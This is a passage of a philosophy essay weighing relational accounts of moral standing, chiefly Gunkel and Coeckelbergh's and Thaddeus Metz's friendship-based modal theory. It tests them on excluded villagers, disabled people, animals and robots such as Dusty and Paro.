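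If we applied the criterion to the marsh people, it would wrongly deny them standing. They take no part in village life, the villagers do not depend on them, and hardly anyone in the villages is fond of them. Even if the marsh people cut all the reeds for the village roofs, the villagers might regard the reed-cutters as interchangeable. Liu and Wang offer their criterion for social robots, so they need not accept this result. But a relationalist who adopts it should explain why a robot must be irreplaceable to others to have standing and a person need not be. The natural explanation is that a person's life can go well or badly for her, however easily others could replace her.

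### A standard that nobody confers

The same problem keeps coming back, and we can state it generally. Let L be any limit on which relations confer standing, such as "only relations that leave both sides able to resist". We can then ask why L applies in the valley:

1. Either L applies there because the people of the valley accept it, or it applies whether or not they accept it.
2. If it applies because they accept it, they can escape it by rejecting it, and L does not protect the marsh people.
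3. If it applies whether or not they accept it, at least one standard for who counts does not come from the valley's own relations and practices.

A relationalist might say that L applies only if people accept it freely and with full information. But this is another limit, and we can ask whether it too applies because people accept it. She could also appeal to the practices of a larger community to which the valley belongs. That might help the marsh people, but not if the larger community excludes them too.

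The argument does not refute every relational account. A relationalist can choose the last option and hold, as a principle that binds everyone, that people must answer to those they dominate. This principle is about relations, and nobody has to confer it. But she gives up the idea that standing rests entirely on what people confer through their practices. She also can no longer object to the properties view merely because it relies on a standard that no community created. She still has to defend her principle, which is hard to do without mentioning what domination does to the people who suffer it.

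### Properties as they appear within relations

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh anticipate the objection that their view brings properties back. Besides Sætra and Nyholm, they discuss Abootaleb Safdari, who calls Coeckelbergh's version of the view "superficial" because it risks returning to the approach it was meant to replace. They reply that their view keeps properties but "simply alters their function", and they cite Joshua Gellers, who points out that Coeckelbergh had already allowed for "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" within a social and ecological context in 2010.

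This is the best answer a relationalist has. One way to develop it is to point out that relations help to produce properties. Coeckelbergh argues in *Towards a social-relational approach* that living with intelligent robots changes people, and the point applies more widely. A dog can miss a family only because it has lived with them. The marsh people's low opinion of themselves is real, and the villagers caused it. So a list of someone's properties may leave out a good deal that matters if it ignores how others have treated her.

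A supporter of the properties view can agree with all of this. If living with a family has made the dog capable of missing them, everyone now has a reason not to abandon it. The relationship helps explain this capacity, but the reason comes from the distress the dog would feel. On this reading, relations affect standing only by changing the beings involved in them.

On the more ambitious reading, the relationalist says that we never compare a being's properties with its standing from outside all relationships. When we meet a child who seems hungry, for example, we see in the same moment that someone ought to feed her. On this view, her hunger matters to us as something that appears in that encounter.

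Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have a good reply to the objection that this leaves them unable to distinguish the hungry child from Robovie, whose loneliness also appeared to the children who met it. The reply, which they do not give in these words, is that one appearance can correct another. If we follow the cable from Robovie to the next room, we meet the operator, and the loneliness no longer seems to be there. If we spend longer with the marsh child, she seems hungry again the next day, grows thin, and brightens when someone feeds her. We can see the difference by staying in contact and continuing to pay attention, without stepping outside every relationship.

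This makes sense of how people discover their mistakes, and it explains why the reformer should take villagers to the marsh, where the children's hunger is hard to miss. It also does not require a single, decisive proof that another being has a mind, which the sceptic says we can never obtain.

The answer still has to cover the villagers who never go. In their short, hostile encounters with the marsh people, the children's hunger does not appear as something that matters. If only how others appear within existing relationships counts, the villagers are making no mistake. The relationalist therefore has to appeal to how the children would appear to someone who stayed long enough and paid attention. She has good reason to do so, because she has just used longer contact to explain why Robovie is not lonely.

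The simplest explanation of why longer contact would keep revealing the child's hunger is that she is hungry. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh may decline to give this explanation, because it is a claim about what she is like apart from how she appears to us, and they can still hold that she has standing. But her standing would then depend on encounters that the villagers have never had and may never have, so the villagers would not confer it on her and could not take it away.

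## Grounding standing in the capacity for relationships

If the marsh people's standing depends on relationships that others could have with them, the villagers cannot take it away by refusing to have any. Thaddeus Metz builds a theory on this idea in *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2011), where he uses the cases of the hermit and the prisoner to argue against accounts that require an actual relationship. He then proposes that a being has moral standing roughly to the extent that it can have a certain kind of relationship with human beings. Philosophers call claims about what is possible "modal", so this is a modal relational view. He developed it further in a 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*, and in several replies to critics.

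Unlike the colour model that Köhler discusses, this view does not need to specify which observers are suitable. Metz can say that a visitor who despises hermits is able to befriend one but doesn't.

### Subjects and objects of friendship

Metz takes his account of the relationship from sub-Saharan African thought about community. It has two parts:

- *Identifying with others:* thinking of oneself and them as a "we", and cooperating with them to reach shared goals.
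- *Solidarity:* caring how their lives go, and helping them out of sympathy and for their own sake.

Coates explains in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status* why Metz requires both thinking of oneself and others as "we" and caring about their good. Colleagues in a company may think of themselves as "we" without caring about one another's good, and a donor may help strangers without feeling any sense of belonging with them. Metz says the combination is roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

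A being can take part in such a relationship as a subject, by identifying with others and helping them, or as an object, when others identify with it and help it. When a woman nurses a sick dog, she is the subject and the dog is the object. On this account, the dog does not have to respond or even be able to, whereas Noddings's early view required a response.

Metz uses this distinction to grade moral standing:

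- A being that can be both a subject and an object of friendship with human beings has full standing.
- A being that can only be an object has partial standing.
- A being that can be neither has no standing.

Partial standing comes in degrees, but only large differences in the capacity for relationships affect it. If people could befriend dogs slightly more easily than cats, dogs and cats would still have the same standing.

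In his chapter of *African Agrarian Philosophy* (Tosam and Masitera, 2023), Metz explains what the grades imply when interests conflict. The urgent interests of a being with full standing, such as staying alive, come before those of a being with partial standing, but the latter's urgent interests come before anybody's trivial ones. A driver who must hit either a person or an animal should therefore hit the animal, but nobody may kill an animal merely because it tastes good.

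### Applying the theory to the excluded

Metz uses "capable" to mean able in principle, without any change to the being's nature. People may be unable to befriend someone because they do not know she exists, believe false things about her, or find her frightening or disgusting. She may be unable to befriend them because she is asleep, drunk or too ill to help anyone, or because she chooses not to sympathise. On his view, none of these obstacles affects her standing, because removing them would not require changing her nature. A rock, by contrast, can never be an object of friendship, because it has no life that could go better or worse.

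Suppose again that, out of fear, the other captives on the *Recovery* avoided the girl whom Captain Kimber killed. Their fear and the crew's contempt are the kind of obstacles that Metz sets aside. She could have cared for others and others could have cared for her, so she had full standing. Kimber therefore wronged her when he beat her, even though no abolitionist had yet heard of her. Traders could not lower her standing by separating her from her family, either. In *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights*, Metz stresses that his account does not base dignity on group membership, so it does not exclude people whom no group accepts.

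The hermit and the prisoner also have full standing, however isolated they are. But the hermit may be acting wrongly by staying away from others, since Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, accepts that people have, roughly, a duty to come closer to others. He suggests that it might still be wrong to force the hermit back into company, and that a duty to treat oneself in a friendly way could sometimes justify solitude.

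If the disabled girl in the understaffed institution will never be aware of other people as beings with minds, she cannot be a subject of friendship. But a carer could still think of her as one of us, and comfort and feed her for her own sake. That possibility gives her partial moral standing whether or not anyone does these things, so the worker who stops bringing her bottles wrongs her.

A dog has partial standing for the same reason, though Metz ranks it below the girl. He places chimpanzees and gorillas highest among animals because they show some ability to sympathise and cooperate. He holds that mosquitoes have no standing because they appear to have neither goals nor a quality of life.

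### Can anyone do Dusty a favour?

The family's robot vacuum, Dusty, meets part of the definition. The daughter thinks of Dusty as one of the family, and her brother lifts the chairs so it can finish the floor. But solidarity requires helping someone for her own sake, which is possible only if things can go well or badly for her. If nothing is good or bad for Dusty, charging its battery benefits only the family. Dusty has no standing and the man clinging to the fence has full standing, regardless of how many people love either of them.

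A vacuum cleaner can be good at cleaning. Metz considers this kind of goodness in a footnote to his 2022 book, which Coates quotes. He allows that solidarity can include helping a being be a good member of its kind, but only if the being also has a welfare. He says this condition most easily excludes knives and cancers.

Coates replies that the condition looks stipulated to get the right answer, and that the theory doesn't need it. A collector may care about a knife's sharpness for its own sake, but he does not think of himself and the knife as "we", and nobody can feel solidarity with a cancer. Coates therefore drops the condition and argues that the theory should give some standing to trees, soils and waters, which many African writers regard as members of the same community as human beings.

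Dusty shows the risk of dropping the welfare condition. People may not form a "we" with knives, but some do with machines, as the soldiers apparently did with Boomer. Without the condition, a much-loved vacuum cleaner might have moral standing. Metz could defend the condition better than he does in his footnote by arguing that we can't be friends with a thing for its own sake if nothing we do makes any difference to it. Coates anticipates this argument and replies that "friendship" is only a rough translation, and that "harmony" fits the African sources better. Even so, there is good reason to keep the condition in a theory of whom we can wrong, since it is hard to see how we could wrong something that can't be made worse off.

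In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp apply the theory to chatbots such as Replika, which some people treat as companions. They suggest that, on one interpretation, these chatbots are already objects of friendliness. On Metz's definition, however, users' affection is not enough to establish this. If a chatbot has a good that people can promote or damage, it has at least partial standing, and if it can also care about others for their own sake, it may have full standing. If it has no such good, it cannot be an object of friendliness in Metz's sense.

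### Is the capacity just another property?

The theory easily accounts for the hermit's standing, because he keeps his capacity for friendship when he lives alone. But he keeps his capacity to feel pain in the same way, so one may wonder whether the theory is still relational. Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, reports that Metz ties the capacity to a being's "nature" or "biological constitution". Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, also describes Metz as deriving persons' status from "value-conferring properties", as a supporter of the properties view would.

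Metz answers that the capacity for friendship with humans involves an essential connection to another being, which an intrinsic property does not. The distinction is fair. Whether an average adult can carry a suitcase depends on how strong adults are as well as on the suitcase's weight, so if adults became weaker, the suitcase could stop being portable without changing. Similarly, whether humans can befriend a dog depends on humans as well as on the dog.

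He also uses this feature to account for judgements that are hard to explain on the properties view. A newborn and a late foetus can be alike internally, yet many people think the newborn has higher standing. Metz suggests this may be because people can relate more easily to a newborn, which cries, looks them in the eye and is out in the world, than to a foetus, which is "cloistered".

But a prisoner is cloistered too, and Metz says the prisoner's wall does not matter. Metz answers that the foetus, unlike the prisoner, is cloistered by its nature. That is hard to accept if we compare a foetus at thirty-two weeks with a premature baby of the same age in an incubator. A caesarean section changes where the baby is and who can see her, which seems much more like removing a wall than changing her nature.

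The suitcase comparison also works better for objects of friendship than for subjects. The hermit's ability to sympathise and to act for another person's sake is a fact about him, much as rationality would be. Since this ability raises him from partial to full standing, his full standing depends on something very close to an ordinary property. The theory is most clearly relational when it ranks beings that can only be objects of friendship, such as dogs and severely disabled people, because their standing depends partly on what other beings are like.

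Woodard also finds it puzzling that the capacity for friendship, rather than friendship itself, should have the highest value. Metz has to say this, because if actual friendships were what mattered, the hermit would again lack moral standing. But that doesn't explain why the claim is true. A supporter of the properties view can say more simply that we should not hurt the hermit because it hurts him.

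### Creatures that people cannot love

On Metz's account, an individual's disgust or prejudice doesn't affect a being's moral standing, but the limits of human nature can lower it. He says that fish may rank below other animals partly because of "the dispositions of human nature", and that dogs would rank above mice if humans, fully informed about both, were by nature much better at befriending dogs. He therefore has to distinguish prejudice from human nature, but a widespread horror of snakes could plausibly be either.

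Calcott and Earp mention octopuses and intelligent aliens that might think, suffer and care for one another, yet lack full standing because they cannot fully commune with typical humans. Molefe's *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status* (2017) raises a similar objection. In the version that Metz discusses, Molefe imagines Martians who are very like us but cannot, for some biological reason, interact with humans at all. Molefe thinks they would still have moral standing.

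Metz denies this. He asks what we could owe the Martians if nothing we did could help or harm them. He adds that they could still be valuable for their own sake and even have dignity, since a thing can have value without anyone owing it anything.

This is a good answer about beings we cannot affect, but there might also be beings we can affect but cannot love. Suppose divers discover an intelligent species of squid that fills every human who comes near it with a revulsion that practice cannot remove. Nobody can enjoy the squids' company or sympathise with them, but a factory can easily poison their water.

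Metz would probably say that the squids have standing. In Tosam and Masitera's volume, he writes that, roughly, a being has moral standing if it has intentional states (such as desires) and a quality of life, and we are in a position to affect it. In his 2025 reply, he says that all animals with intentions and a welfare have standing. On this view, the squids count because they have minds and we can affect them, not because we can love them. Human affection could change only how highly they rank.

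Molefe also imagines that humans have died out and Martians live on Earth among the animals. Metz accepts that these Martians might have duties to one another and to animals, but says his theory covers only the duties of human agents. He thinks moral words get part of their meaning from what a group of speakers originally applied them to, so agents with different "biological, social, and environmental backgrounds" might mean something different by "wrong".

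As a result, the theory leaves open whether a Martian who found the disabled girl would owe her anything. It also lets the villagers in the valley argue that, because their social background differs from ours, their word "wrong" has never applied to what anyone does to marsh people. Metz rejects relativism and intends his theory for all human beings, so he needs to explain why a difference between species can change what "wrong" means when a difference between villages cannot.

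### Human beings with partial standing

In his chapter in *Human Dignity in an African Context* (Molefe and Allsobrook, 2023), Metz concedes, contrary to common opinion, that newborns and some people with severe mental disabilities lack dignity, by which he means the highest standing. He says that mistreating them could still be gravely wrong. In his 2011 article, he also assigns extreme psychopaths only partial standing, but he does not extend this limit to people who merely behave badly.

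Metz does not give people more dignity for being more capable of friendliness. Mother Teresa was presumably better at caring for people than a fairly autistic logician is, but Metz says that both can have the same dignity. He borrows John Rawls's idea of a "range property", on which everyone who has enough of some feature has equal standing. Kantians use the same idea to explain why Einstein did not have more dignity than people of ordinary intelligence. The idea secures equal standing for the logician but not for the disabled girl, who falls below the threshold.

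Samuel and Fayemi (2020) criticize the theory on several points in *A Critique of Thaddeus Metz's Modal Relational Account of Moral Status*. Metz quotes them as saying that the theory would support the "domination" of incapacitated humans. He replies that it already forbids people to hunt animals for sport or hurt them to test cosmetics, and that doing such things to a disabled person would be even worse. But he accepts that if a hospital can save only one of two patients, it should choose one who can care about others over one with no awareness of other people, and he asks whether the reader would really decide by tossing a coin.

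Many readers would not, but this may be because they think the first patient has more to lose by dying, which is consistent with equal standing. We can remove this complication by supposing that both patients are in equally severe pain and will recover, but there is only one dose of morphine. Under Metz's rule, the patient with full standing would get it every time the choice came up, whereas tossing a coin seems much fairer.

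Woodard makes a similar point with two imaginary individuals, Agent and Patient. Agent has by nature the capacity to act, but something prevents her from ever using it. Patient lacks the capacity altogether. We can benefit only one of them, and the benefit would be the same for either. Metz's theory favours Agent, but Woodard cannot see why Agent's interests should matter more.

The example also shows how much depends on what belongs to someone's nature. Suppose Agent cannot act because staff have drugged her since birth, and Patient cannot act because of a gene. If doctors then learn to correct the gene, it is unclear whether they have removed an obstacle or changed Patient's nature. Dementia is just as hard to classify. Metz's 2025 reply cites dementia as an example of why a human being might have only partial standing, yet he says that someone too ill to help others keeps full standing.

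Metz still wants to rank the disabled girl above any animal. He argues that people are much better able to befriend her than to befriend a dog, and his evidence is that people generally do more for severely disabled humans than for animals. Molefe objects that doing more for someone does not show that she has higher standing, since parents do more for their own children. Metz replies that he is talking about how people in general treat kinds of beings, not how one person treats another.

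The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf objects that this confuses what we do with what we are capable of doing. Metz maintains that what people often do is evidence of what they can do. Moellendorf also cites evidence that some animals, including wolves and orcas, cooperate with people, something severely disabled people may be unable to do. Metz doubts that the animals are aware of human minds and restrain themselves for our sake, and he adds that disabled humans are more like us in their biology, psychology and social nature than any animal is.

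The evidence from behaviour is weaker than Metz suggests. Not long ago, many societies shut disabled people away in the institutions that McMahan describes, while families doted on their dogs. Metz would surely say that prejudice hid what people could have done for disabled people. But someone can say the same about how we treat pigs today. We can use behaviour as evidence of capacity only if we can already tell when prejudice is distorting it.

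### What becomes of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's aims

Metz's theory shares some of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's aims. It gives friendship a central place in morality, includes most animals, and could in principle include machines. It does not require a being to be rational before we owe it anything. Metz also agrees with them that we should not wait for a being to prove itself useful or clever before we befriend it.

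The biggest change is that nobody confers standing. Filip Maj complained that, on Metz's theory, animals matter only because we choose them. Metz replied that he holds nearly the opposite, and that "one ought to commune with a being because one can". The villagers' declaration about the marsh people is therefore false. The drawback is that Metz ranks beings before any encounter, and measures them by what typical human beings can do. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object to traditional accounts of standing partly because those accounts put human beings at the centre.

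Metz also gives up their hope of avoiding difficult questions about minds. Like *Towards a social-relational approach*, he does not require certainty about what an entity is really like, but he cannot rely only on how it appears to us. To decide whether a being has any standing, he has to know whether its life can go better or worse. For full standing, he has to know whether it is aware of other minds and can act for their sake, which is why he and Moellendorf argue about wolves.

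Köhler argued that regard for robots depends on what we believe about their minds, and Metz's theory has the same consequence. Suppose the woman in the nursing home asks whether she wrongs her robot seal, Paro, by leaving it in a cupboard. Coeckelbergh would have her consider how Paro appears to her after a year with it. Metz would have to find out whether anything is good or bad for Paro, and he may not be able to learn that from her year with it.
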